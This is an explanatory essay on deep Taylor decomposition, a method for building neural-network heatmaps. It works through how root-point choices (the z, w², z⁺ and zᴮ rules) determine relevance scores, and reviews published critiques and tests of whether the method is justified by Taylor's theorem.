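The condition b_j ≤ 0 ensures that a root exists, because the neuron then outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. With a positive bias there may be no root. For example, max(0, 3x₁ + 0.5x₃ + 1) never falls below 1 if its inputs cannot be negative. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the all-zero input is not a valid root point if the biases are strictly negative, because every neuron is switched off there and the gradient is zero. This matters little for a single neuron, because the all-zero input is needed only to prove that a root exists, and the search stops earlier, at the point where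 the neuron switches off.

A negative bias gets no relevance but reduces the amount shared among the inputs. If the small neuron had a bias of −1, its output at (2, 1, 2) would be 4, and the z⁺-rule would give x₁ and x₃ relevances of 3.43 and 0.57 instead of 4.29 and 0.71.

### The search direction determines the rule

To find a root, start at x and move in a straight line in some direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero. With t as the distance along v, the root is x̃ = x + tv. The neuron's sum starts at h and changes by t · Σ w_k v_k, so it reaches zero at

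t = −h / Σ w_k v_k.

The difference x_i − x̃_i is −t v_i. Multiplying it by the weight w_i gives the relevance that input i receives from this neuron:

R_i = h · (v_i w_i) / Σ v_k w_k.

With several hidden neurons, each input adds up what it receives from all of them.

The formula conserves relevance for any direction that leads to a root, because the numerators add up to the denominator. It gives non-negative scores only if every v_i is zero or has the same sign as the weight w_i. Non-negative scores therefore depend on the choice of search direction and do not follow from Taylor's theorem.

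The z-rule in Montavon and colleagues' supplement can give negative relevances, although it uses the same formula that gives the non-negative ones. It searches for a root from x straight towards the all-zero input, so the search direction is v = x. For the small neuron, y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃) at (2, 1, 2), the root is (0, 0, 0) and the relevances are 6, −2 and 1, the same as the gradient × input scores.

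**The w²-rule.** If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is always available. It lies in the direction of the gradient, so v = w, and the formula becomes

R_i = h · w_i² / Σ w_k².

For the small neuron, the squared weights are 9, 4 and 0.25, which add up to 13.25. The root is (0.868, 1.755, 1.811), and the relevances are 3.40, 1.51 and 0.09.

These proportions are the same as in a squared saliency map. For a single neuron, sensitivity analysis and this form of deep Taylor decomposition therefore rank the inputs identically, and differ only in that the relevances add up to the output. In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues describe the w²-rule as sensitivity times saliency, where saliency means the neuron's activation. With several hidden neurons, the two methods differ further because sensitivity analysis adds up an input's derivatives before squaring, so opposite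 effects can cancel, while the w²-rule squares the weights first.

The w²-rule divides the relevance among the inputs without using their values. At (1, 0, 0) the small neuron's output is 3 and comes entirely from x₁, yet x₂ gets 0.91 and x₃ gets 0.06. The root for this input is (0.321, 0.453, −0.113). Its negative third coordinate is a problem if the inputs are the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative.

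**The z⁺-rule.** For inputs that cannot be negative, Montavon and colleagues gave up on the nearest root and looked for a direction that is sure to lead to an admissible one. They move only the inputs with positive weights, and move them towards zero. Inputs with negative weights keep their values. At the far end of this path, only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the neuron must have switched off by then. The direction is v_i = x_i for positive weights and 0 for the others, which gives

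R_i = h · x_i w_i⁺ / Σ x_k w_k⁺,

where w_i⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For the small neuron, v = (2, 0, 2), so x₁ and x₃ shrink together while x₂ stays at 1, and the output reaches zero at (0.571, 1, 0.571). Both x₁ and x₃ move by 1.429, and multiplying this by their weights gives relevances of 4.29 and 0.71. Since x₂ does not move, its relevance is −2 × 0 = 0.

**The zᴮ-rule.** Pixels have a lowest and a highest possible value, l_i and h_i, with zero between them or at one end. The B stands for this box of allowed values. The search moves each pixel with a positive weight towards its lowest value and each pixel with a negative weight towards its highest. With all pixels at these least favourable values, the neuron is certain to be off. The resulting rule is

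R_i = h · (x_i w_i − l_i w_i⁺ − h_i w_i⁻) / Σ (x_k w_k − l_k w_k⁺ − h_k w_k⁻),

where w_i⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The numerator is just the size of the weight times the distance between the pixel and its least favourable value, so it is never negative.

If all three inputs of the small neuron are bounded between 0 and 2, their least favourable values are 0, 2 and 0. The numerators are 3 × 2 = 6, 2 × 1 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which give relevances of 3.33, 1.11 and 0.56. The root is (0.889, 1.556, 0.889).

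| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Distance to root | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule (signed) | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| w²-rule | (3, −2, 0.5) | (0.868, 1.755, 1.811) | 1.37 | 3.40 | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 0, 2) | (0.571, 1, 0.571) | 2.02 | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds 0 and 2 | (2, −1, 2) | (0.889, 1.556, 0.889) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

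Each of the four rows adds up to 5, and the Taylor expansion is exact in every case because the neuron is linear between the input and the root.

The zᴮ-rule's scores match those of the absolute-size rule that Bach and colleagues rejected, but only because x₂ = 1 lies halfway between its bounds. If the upper bound for x₂ were 10, x₂ would get 3.6 of the 5 and become the most relevant input, though neither the neuron nor the input would have changed. Pixels have natural bounds, but for a blood test or a house price someone would have to choose them.

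### What a positive score for x₂ means

Relative to a reference of zero, x₂ is negative evidence, but none of the non-negative rules shows this. The z⁺-rule gives x₂ zero relevance because x₂ has the same value in the input as at the root. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule give it positive relevance because x₂ has a negative weight, so the output rises when x₂ is lower in the input than at the root. Its value is 1 in the input, compared with 1.755 at the root under the w²-rule and 1.556 under the zᴮ-rule.

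The scores of 0, 1.51 and 1.11 therefore don't contradict each other. The z⁺-rule attributes the neuron's rise from zero to 5 to x₁ and x₃, and treats the amount by which x₂ holds it back as fixed. The w²- and zᴮ-rules also give x₂ relevance for not holding the neuron back more. This can make sense for images. A 4 would look like a 9 if the gap at its top were closed, so the dark pixels in the gap are evidence for a 4. A rule that gave relevance only to the pen strokes would miss that evidence.

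The difference becomes clearer if x₂ varies while x₁ and x₃ stay at 2:

| x₂ | Output | z-rule (signed) | w²-rule | z⁺-rule | zᴮ-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 2.11 | 0 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

Under the zᴮ-rule, the relevance of x₂ falls as x₂ rises and lowers the output further, reaching zero when x₂ is at its upper bound. The w²-rule always gives x₂ 30% of the output, so its relevance falls only because the output shrinks. Under the z⁺-rule, the relevance of x₂ does not change. The signed score and the zᴮ-score look very different, but both fall as x₂ rises, and they measure the same effect from opposite ends of its range.

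These rules satisfy the no-contradiction assumption through their choice of reference, without testing whether the assumption holds. The w²- and zᴮ-rules compare each input with a value that makes the input look favourable or neutral. The z⁺-rule leaves unfavourable inputs unchanged in the reference.

### Several hidden neurons

With more than one hidden neuron, an input can raise one of them and lower another. An example from the 2017 tutorial shows both the benefit and the cost of ignoring the second effect. Montavon and colleagues build the function max(x₁, x₂), for inputs that are not negative, from three ReLU neurons:

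y = 0.5 max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂).

They use it to argue for the z⁺-rule on the grounds of continuity, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. At (4, 3.99), gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 0. At (3.99, 4), the scores are swapped, although the input has barely changed. The z⁺-rule gives about 2 to each input in both cases.

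Gibaru and Nyiri found the same advantage in VGG-16, a large image classifier. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input, the signed map, which is gradient × input on this network, changed by 1.5%. The maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

At (4, 1), though, x₂ has no effect on the output, because the maximum is 4 for any x₂ between 0 and 4. In the network, x₂ subtracts 0.5 from the first term and adds 0.5 to the third. Gradient × input sums these contributions and gives x₂ a score of 0. The z⁺-rule counts only the positive contribution, so it gives x₂ a relevance of 0.5.

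An input can even lower the output and still get positive relevance. If the weight of x₂ in the first neuron were twice as large, making the term 0.5 max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), the output at (4, 1) would be 3.5, and removing x₂ would raise it to 4. The z⁺-rule would still give x₂ a relevance of 0.5. A bright pixel in a map made with this rule has therefore raised at least one hidden neuron, but its overall effect on the output may be zero or negative. This ambiguity is more serious than the one for a single neuron, where the rule never gives positive relevance to an input that lowers the output.

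### Choosing a root point

Montavon and colleagues match each rule to a type of input: the w²-rule to unrestricted values, the z⁺-rule to non-negative values and the zᴮ-rule to pixels. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the type of input doesn't determine which root point to use, since many are admissible for each type, and conclude that there is no principled way to choose among them. The small neuron example supports their argument, because the inputs (2, 1, 2) and all four root points in the table above are non-negative, yet the score of x₂ ranges from −2 to 1.51 depending on the root point.

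Gibaru and Nyiri reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They prove that each of these propagation rules is the unique solution of an optimisation problem, once someone has chosen reference proportions for sharing the relevance. If the reference proportions include negative numbers, the scores can be negative too. Their theorem does not determine which reference proportions are right, and they say that it does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

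Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, propose choosing the search direction based on how the data vary. They split an input into the signal the neuron detects and noise or distraction. In these terms, the signed z-rule assumes that the input contains no noise, and the w²-rule assumes that the signal lies along the neuron's weights. Either assumption can be wrong, because a network may use some of its weights only to subtract a distracting pattern.

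Kindermans and colleagues' alternative estimates the signal's direction from the training data. They compared it with other rules on a small digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, adding increasing amounts of noise to the images. The maps from the z-rule were crisp without noise and got worse as noise increased. The maps from the learned direction and from a variant of the w²-rule changed much less. The variant gave positive relevance to the entire image, while the learned direction concentrated relevance on the centre, where the digits differ. The learned direction and the saliency map both marked the gap at the top of a 4. Kindermans and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it consists mostly of looking at a few digits, so it is better evidence that the choice of direction matters than that any particular direction is best.

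*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) introduces PatternAttribution, a method that learns root points for deep Taylor decomposition from data. The choice of root point is still left to the user. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition: the root point, and what to do with the part of the output that the expansion leaves over.

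### The test on pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the one-layer rules on the digit detector whose sensitivity maps had bright borders. Each image was 28 × 56 pixels and showed two MNIST digits side by side. Positive examples paired a digit from 0 to 3 with a distractor. The network had 400 hidden neurons, and the researchers kept all biases at or below zero during training, as the theory requires.

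The target outputs were 100 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, so every positive example had about the same amount of relevance to distribute and the negative examples had close to none. These targets also made the task fit the definitions well, because the output represented the presence of an object.

Black pixels had the value −0.5 and white ones 1.5, and these values were also the bounds for the zᴮ-rule. The z⁺-rule was unsuitable because pixels could be negative. The researchers compared the w²-rule, the zᴮ-rule, sensitivity analysis and a Taylor expansion of the whole network at its nearest root. For the Taylor expansion, they accepted as the root the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value.

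All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit to detect. The whole-network expansion highlighted only parts of it. The w²-rule's maps looked similar but were blurred and not quite aligned with the digit. The zᴮ-rule's maps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and aligned well with it.

To check conservation, Montavon and colleagues plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images. The two matched for the w²- and zᴮ-rules, but the whole-network expansion lost a large fraction of the output. Stopping at a tenth of the original output explains a loss of at most 10% of that output, so the rest must have gone into the higher-order terms that the method ignores. To check positivity, they counted how often each relevance value occurred. The whole-network expansion produced mostly positive values, and the w²- and zᴮ-rules produced no negative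 ones. The zᴮ-rule spread the relevance over more pixels than the whole-network expansion did, with fewer very high scores.

These plots are weak evidence for deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon and colleagues had already proved that both rules are consistent on a network of this kind, so the plots could only have revealed a programming error. A heatmap that put the whole output on the top left pixel would also have passed both checks. The position of the relevance is better evidence, because the digit's location is known, but the researchers judged it by eye.

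The supplement to the paper compares the same network's maps with those of signed LRP rules, which showed negative relevance in the black areas of the images. Montavon and colleagues list this negative relevance among the artefacts of those rules, but whether it is an artefact depends on the reference value. Suppose a hidden neuron has a weight of 3 for a black pixel, whose value is −0.5. If the reference is zero, a dark grey, the pixel contributes −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, since a white stroke there would have raised the neuron's output. The zᴮ-rule gives the same pixel zero because it uses the least favourable value as the reference, which for a positive weight is black. If the weight is −2 instead, the zᴮ-rule's numerator for the black pixel is 2 × 2 = 4, because white is 2 higher than black and a white stroke would have lowered the output by 4.

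In the supplement, Montavon and colleagues also report that the signed rules gave sharper maps than deep Taylor decomposition and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They could not yet explain why, and left the question to future work.

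## Extending deep Taylor decomposition to deep networks, and whether Taylor's theorem supports it

In a one-layer network, the relevance of each hidden neuron equals its activation, the value it outputs. That relevance is a single ReLU function of the inputs, so its roots are easy to find. In a deeper network, relevance in the lower layers doesn't have this form.

Suppose that x₁ of the small neuron, y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃), comes from another neuron one layer down,

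x₁ = max(0, p − q),

where p = 3 and q = 1 are two pixels, so x₁ is still 2. With x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2 as before, the z⁺-rule gives x₁ a relevance of 4.29. Passing this on to p and q takes another Taylor expansion, which needs a formula for the relevance of x₁ and a point where that relevance is zero. The formula is

R₁ = 3x₁ · y / (3x₁ + 0.5x₃).

The true formula for a neuron's relevance involves x₂ and x₃ as well as x₁, and it is not linear in x₁. With more layers above, it would also involve their weights and relevances. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace it with a relevance model, a simpler function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. They give the model the same structure as the one-layer network so that the one-layer rules apply to it. If every layer passes on its full relevance and no share is negative, the heatmap's scores add up to the relevance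 at the output and none of them is negative.

### A trained relevance model

The first version, the min-max model, predicts the relevance of neuron k with a set of new ReLU neurons:

R̂_k = Σ_j y_j, with y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j) and a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l v_lj + d_j).

Here x_i are the activations in the layer below and R_l the relevances in the layer above. Training adjusts the parameters v and d to minimize the squared error between the predicted and actual relevance.

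The bias a_j carries information from the higher layers. If those layers detect nothing relevant that matches feature j, a_j becomes strongly negative and keeps y_j at zero. In the task with pairs of digits, for example, a neuron that detects a vertical stroke may respond equally to the target digit and the distractor, and only the higher layers have the information needed to distinguish the relevant stroke.

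Because a_j is never positive, the one-layer rules work on this model, with the trained weights v in place of the network's own. The result is approximate because the bias depends slightly on the input, though the method treats it as fixed, and because how closely the relevances add up to the output depends on how well the model fits. The map also depends on the weights of a second network, trained to approximate the first one's relevances. Montavon and colleagues did not want to train another model for every neuron in a large network that may itself have taken months to train.

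### The training-free model

Their second version needs no training. If the layer above has already used the z⁺-rule, the relevance of neuron k is

R_k = x_k · c_k, with c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ R_l / Σ_k′ x_k′ w_k′l⁺.

So far this is exact, since it is only the z⁺-rule with x_k factored out. The approximation is to treat c_k as a constant, on the grounds that it depends only weakly on the neurons below. R_k is then a ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by the positive constant c_k. It has the same roots as x_k, and c_k cancels out when the rule divides the relevance into shares. The one-layer rules therefore apply unchanged, and there is no need to calculate c_k.

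The argument requires c_k to be positive, so it assumes the z⁺-rule in the layer above. Repeating the argument one layer down requires the z⁺-rule in the current layer as well. Only the bottom layer can use another rule, because the argument is not repeated below it.

On the small neuron it is possible to check how constant the factor is. The table varies x₁ and leaves x₂ and x₃ alone:

| x₁ | Output y | Actual factor c₁ | Actual relevance of x₁ | Relevance if c₁ stays at 2.14 |
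|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.14 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 11 | 2.54 | 10.15 | 8.57 |

The factor varies widely because of x₂. If x₂ were zero, c₁ would be exactly 3 in every row. More generally, leaving pooling aside, the factor is constant at every layer of a network with non-negative inputs and no negative weights or biases. It varies when some inputs counteract others. The training-free model is therefore most accurate where the assumption of no contradictory evidence holds, and least accurate where negative evidence nearly cancels the positive.

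Pooling layers, which combine several neurons into one value, need a further approximation. If four neurons have activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the layer passes on only the largest, its output is 4, or 40% of their sum. Montavon and colleagues treat this ratio as constant too, noting that it stays the same if the neurons swap values or if all of them grow by the same factor. It changes if only one of them grows. Their rule divides the relevance in proportion to activation, so the four neurons receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it, although only the first determined the output.

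### The full procedure

For a trained image classifier, the method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, store every activation, and set the relevance of the chosen output to its class score.
2. Go back through the layers with the z⁺-rule. At pooling layers, divide relevance in proportion to activation. Skip normalisation layers, which rescale activations, as if they were absent.
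3. In the first convolutional layer, use the zᴮ-rule with the lowest and highest possible pixel values.
4. Add up the relevances of the three colour channels at each pixel.

This takes one forward and one backward pass. If p and q can range from 0 to 3, the zᴮ-rule splits x₁'s score of 4.29 into 2.57 for p and 1.71 for q. Gradient × input would give them 9 and −3. As with the single neuron, q gets a positive score because its value is lower than it could have been.

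In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues limit the z⁺-rule to neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias, but large networks trained by other people also have positive biases. A positive bias can be treated as an extra neuron that receives a share of the output, which adds max(0, b_j) to the rule's denominator. With a bias of +1, the small neuron would output 6, and the z⁺-rule would give 4.5 to x₁, 0.75 to x₃ and 0.75 to the bias, so the inputs would account for 5.25 of the 6. A heatmap from such a network contains no negative scores, but its total can be less than the class score.

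### Results on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues first repeated their digit experiment with a deeper network. Its first layer had 400 ReLU neurons, whose outputs were summed in groups of four to give 100 values. These fed a second layer of 400 neurons, which fed a single output. They trained a min-max model for the first layer, using the relevances from the z⁺-rule in the layer above as targets.

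Sensitivity analysis and a Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete maps, and the whole-network expansion again left part of the output unattributed. The two versions of deep Taylor decomposition covered the whole digit and produced maps much like those from the one-layer network. Relevance scores summed almost exactly to the output with the min-max model, and exactly with the training-free one.

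The exact total is not evidence for the constant-factor approximation, because the factor cancels out of the shares and the total would be right however badly the approximation failed. The similarity between the min-max and training-free maps is slightly better evidence, since the min-max model learned from actual relevances, but it comes from a visual comparison of a few digits.

For photographs, they used two existing ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining them. Searching for roots of the whole network took too much computation at this size, so they compared the training-free method with sensitivity analysis and, in their supplement, with signed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They took the pictures from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons and showed the maps for eight of them, plus a volcano in close-up.

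Sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels. Deep Taylor maps covered the object and emphasised parts such as a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle. In pictures of two frogs or two stupas, the maps marked both. They put little relevance on the wood grain behind the matches or the grass behind the motorcycle. They put a lot of it on the background when the picture showed a flock of sheep against a background of the same colour, or a scooter in a busy street.

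This evidence is entirely visual. Montavon and colleagues did not remove the highlighted pixels from these photographs to see whether the class score fell. They judged GoogLeNet's maps to be better because more of the relevance was on the object, and attributed this to the network's higher accuracy. But a map that marks the background may accurately reflect a network that uses the background. For the sheep and the scooter, they blame both the network and the heatmapping procedure, but the pictures don't show how much each contributed.

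They also see it as an advantage that the method produced similar maps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. They contrast this with signed LRP, whose best setting varied. One setting worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogLeNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor decomposition has no such setting to tune. However, maps for two networks can also be similar because they depend little on the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that deep Taylor maps are independent of the parameters of later layers.

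Some of the detail in the maps comes from the network's layout. In the close-up of the volcano, the relevance forms a grid. The grid is coarser for CaffeNet, which applies its first-layer filters every four pixels, than for GoogLeNet, which applies them every two. Signed LRP was less prone to this artefact.

### Where a Taylor expansion is valid

The method's theoretical appeal was the claim that its relevances are Taylor terms. The photographs could not show whether this is true, and Sixt and Landgraf examined the question in 2022.

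A ReLU network is linear until some neuron switches on or off, so its inputs fall into regions, each with its own gradient. A Taylor expansion uses the derivatives at the root point, which describe the network only in the root's region. Higher-order terms cannot correct an expansion that crosses into another region, because they are all zero. So the root has to lie in the same linear region as the input, or on its edge.

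Montavon and colleagues expected that breaking the network into small functions would make roots easier to find. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this does not enlarge the set of valid roots. At any layer, a valid root must lie in the region where the network from that layer to the output is linear.

The example with two pixels shows how the root of a lower neuron can end up in a different linear region of the network from the input. To find a root for x₁, the z⁺-rule holds q at 1 and lowers p from 3 to 1, where x₁ reaches zero. But y already reaches zero at p = 4/3, where x₁ is 1/3. Below that, the output neuron is off and the derivative of y with respect to p is 0, compared with 3 at the input. The zᴮ-rule's root, p = q = 1.8, has the same problem.

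The constant-factor approximation hides this. In the first row of the table, it predicts a relevance of 0.71 at x₁ = 1/3, where the actual relevance is zero, so it places the root too far away. Using the actual formula would put the root in the right place, but a first-order expansion there gives p a relevance of only 2.5. Because the formula is nonlinear, the remaining 1.79 of the 4.29 would be in the higher-order terms, so the relevances add up here only with the approximation.

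Sixt and Landgraf make the same objection in general terms. No factor can be constant over all inputs, since a different input can produce a completely different output. A factor could be constant locally if the root stayed in the input's linear region, but the procedure does not ensure that it does.

Non-positive biases do not guarantee a valid root either. Sixt and Landgraf's counterexample is a layer whose biases are all −1, so its gradient at the all-zero input is zero. This matters little for a single neuron, but in a deep network other neurons may switch off before the search reaches its root. The output neuron does so in the two-pixel example, where every bias is zero.

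If a network has no biases, the theorem does support one reference. Samek and colleagues note that multiplying the whole input by any positive number leaves it in the same linear region, since every neuron's sum keeps its sign. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore never crosses a boundary, and in the limit the scores add up to the output. But these are the scores of gradient × input, which in the example are 9 for p, −3 for q, −2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃.

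### Fixed roots and moving roots

Sixt and Landgraf then consider the case where every root is valid. In that case, the result of repeated Taylor expansion depends on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly.

If they stay put, the relevance of each input x_i reduces to

R_i(x) = R_i(x̃) + (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i),

where x̃ is the root point. The first term is whatever relevance remains at the root. If that is zero, the score is the ordinary gradient times the distance from the root, and with a root at zero it is exactly gradient × input. All the layer-by-layer work cancels out. Sixt and Landgraf point out that one fixed root per linear region would be a perfectly reasonable choice, because a user would need to search only once in each region. The root could jump at the boundary between regions, as the gradient does, although the purpose of deep Taylor decomposition was to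 find something more stable than the gradient.

Scores of this kind can be negative. With x₂ and x₃ held fixed, the point p = 2, q = 5/3 is a valid root on the edge of the input's linear region. For the input p = 3, q = 1, it gives scores of 3 and 2, which sum to the output, 5. The input p = 4, q = 2 lies in the same region and has the same output, but its scores are 6 and −1. A fixed root can give one input a map without negative scores, but here it doesn't for every input in the region.

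The z⁺-rule avoids this by choosing a new root for every input. If the roots move, however, the way they move affects the scores in the layers below. The relevance of a hidden neuron with activation a and root ã is a slope times (a − ã). The next expansion needs the derivative of this expression. With a fixed root, the derivative of (a − ã) is 1. If the root depends only on a, it is

1 − dã/da.

This factor is 0.5 if the root moves half as fast as the activation, and −1 if it moves twice as fast, in which case the sign of what the neuron passes down is reversed. Two methods can therefore use the same root for the current image and give the neuron the same relevance, but give the pixels different scores because their roots would move differently if the image changed.

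The theory restricts where a root may lie but doesn't specify how it should move. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that moving roots could justify any explanation, and that a theory under which "anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

The training-free procedure fits neither case neatly. Its roots move with the input, but it treats c_k as constant and so leaves out the effect of that movement on the layers below. This keeps the rules simple and the relevances non-negative, but it departs from Taylor's theorem, which would require differentiating the moving root.

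Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each expansion would then add a higher-order derivative, so a network with n layers would need derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf write that it is unclear how chains of such derivatives behave. The terms that vanish in a ReLU network would also remain in transformers and in LSTMs, a type of network for sequences.

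### Testing the roots

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the rules choose valid roots in practice, using a small untrained network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. Its weights were random and its biases were non-positive. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly, and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input.

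Two points in the same linear region have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test can only overestimate the number of valid roots. The test covered the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule, the signed rule with the all-zero input as its reference, and the γ-rule, which gives positive weights extra influence without ignoring negative ones.

All four rules fell short of the 100% that the theory requires. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave the same network output as the input. Sixt and Landgraf argue that a root that leaves the output unchanged cannot explain it. Some of these matches may be trivial, since a neuron with no relevance to pass on has the input itself as its root.

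The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain because the paper's formula and pseudocode compute the root differently. The step length depends on the neuron's activation in the formula but on its relevance in the pseudocode, and the two usually differ below the top layer. For x₁, the activation is 2 and the relevance is 4.29, so the formula moves p to 1 and the pseudocode would move it to −1.29. Both points lie outside the input's linear region, so the z⁺-rule's root fails in this example either way, but the discrepancy could change how often roots fail.

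A single counterexample refutes the claim that the rules always find valid roots, so a random network of 30 neurons is enough. But it is weak evidence of how often the rules fail in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, leaving less room for a root in each. That is plausible, but their test did not measure it.

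The proofs and the test suggest that Taylor's theorem does not explain why the scores are never negative. Roots that the theorem allows can give negative scores, and the z⁺-rule's roots can lie where the theorem does not apply. As in the one-layer case, the scores are non-negative because the rules use a reference that makes them so.

### Judging the rules by their results

The best defence of the method is that its rules don't need the theorem. The z⁺-rule is a special case of a rule that Bach, Binder and colleagues had already published for LRP without deriving it from a Taylor expansion. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that tests had already supported the LRP rules, and that the choice among them was "mainly heuristic". They offered deep Taylor decomposition as the missing justification. If that justification fails, the rules are heuristics again, but the heatmaps and test results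 don't change.

Samek and colleagues, writing before the 2022 critique, add a second part to this defence. They argue that a plain Taylor expansion explains a deep ReLU network poorly. The input space has so many dimensions that a search can reach many roots, but few are both close to the input and similar to real data, and networks behave unpredictably on inputs that don't resemble real data. The prediction also combines fine detail with the overall picture, which no single linear expansion can capture. Propagation rules avoid noisy gradients and need only one backward pass. Since researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of an explanation, failing to be a strict Taylor expansion does not disqualify a method.

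This is a reasonable defence of using the rules, but it gives up Montavon and colleagues' claim that the theory selects the rule from the type of input, with no settings to tune. Without the theory, the z⁺-rule is one option among many, and its advocates have to show by experiment that it explains networks better than a signed rule does. By 2019, Montavon and others were already recommending different rules for different layers and advising users to ask which kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf take this as confirmation that the choice of rule is left to the user. They also warn that explanations are hard to evaluate empirically, so a defence based on results depends on how reliable the tests are.

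Later work has mostly accepted the criticism or looked for another foundation. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes deep Taylor decomposition as the main basis for many explanation methods, but accepts that its roots can lie beyond the locally linear region and tries to select them better. Sixt's doctoral thesis (2024) repeats the original criticism that the method is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules from an optimisation problem instead of using Taylor's theorem, but the user must still supply the reference proportions.

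## Whether inputs contain negative evidence, and what tests show when the sign is dropped

Taylor's theorem doesn't justify the z⁺-rule, so the rule needs support from experiments. The first question is whether real inputs contain evidence against the predicted class, since deep Taylor decomposition assumes that they don't. Even if such evidence is common, a map without negative scores might lose little, because the negative scores of signed methods could be unreliable.

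### Inputs that lower the score

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes and trained a network to recognise the scene. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, so the object did not indicate which scene was correct. When they removed the object and restored the scene behind it, the network's confidence rose in most of the images it had classified correctly (86.7% according to the paper's text, 79.5% according to its table) and stayed about the same in the rest.

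A dog in a bamboo forest counts against "bamboo forest", at least relative to the bamboo it covers. Removing the dog also brings back bamboo that supports the class, so the dog's pixels may not lower the score by themselves.

Ancona and colleagues tested larger groups of inputs, using a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n inputs, the scores add up to the fall in the class score when the group is set to zero. Occlusion-1 sets one input at a time to zero and records the fall, so it satisfies the property for n = 1. Integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of inputs. No method they compared can satisfy it for every n unless the network is linear, because the joint effect of two inputs can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and one number per input cannot express that.

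They therefore measured how close each method came. For each example and each group size n, they drew 100 random groups of n input features and correlated the sum of each group's scores with the change in output. They varied n from one to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlation over about 1,000 examples per dataset. The datasets were MNIST digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs, ImageNet photographs and IMDB film reviews.

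The small neuron, y = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃) at (2, 1, 2), shows what this correlation can and cannot detect. With n = 2 there are three possible groups:

| Inputs set to zero | Fall in output | Gradient × input | z⁺-rule | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 4 | 4.29 | 5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | −1 | −1 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with the fall | | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

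The z⁺-rule has a perfect correlation here, although it predicts a fall of 0.71 where the output rises by 1. Adding the same amount to every score changes all sums of n scores equally, so the correlation stays the same. Deep Taylor decomposition does not meet the definition of Sensitivity-n whenever removing inputs raises the output, but it could still have had a high correlation.

A high correlation doesn't establish that the signs are right, which weakens one of Ancona and colleagues' arguments. They found correlations close to one for at least some values of n, and since all their methods give signed scores, they concluded that inputs can contain negative evidence and that the methods can report it correctly. Their better evidence is a direct test in which the score for "0" went up as they removed the lowest-scoring pixels of a handwritten 0 one after another.

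For the same digit, a 0, the number of pixels removed determines which method's ranking has the larger effect. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the 0, and Occlusion-1 did not. In this data, removing a pixel means turning it mid-grey. Removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that changing several pixels in the middle together matters, even though changing one hardly does.

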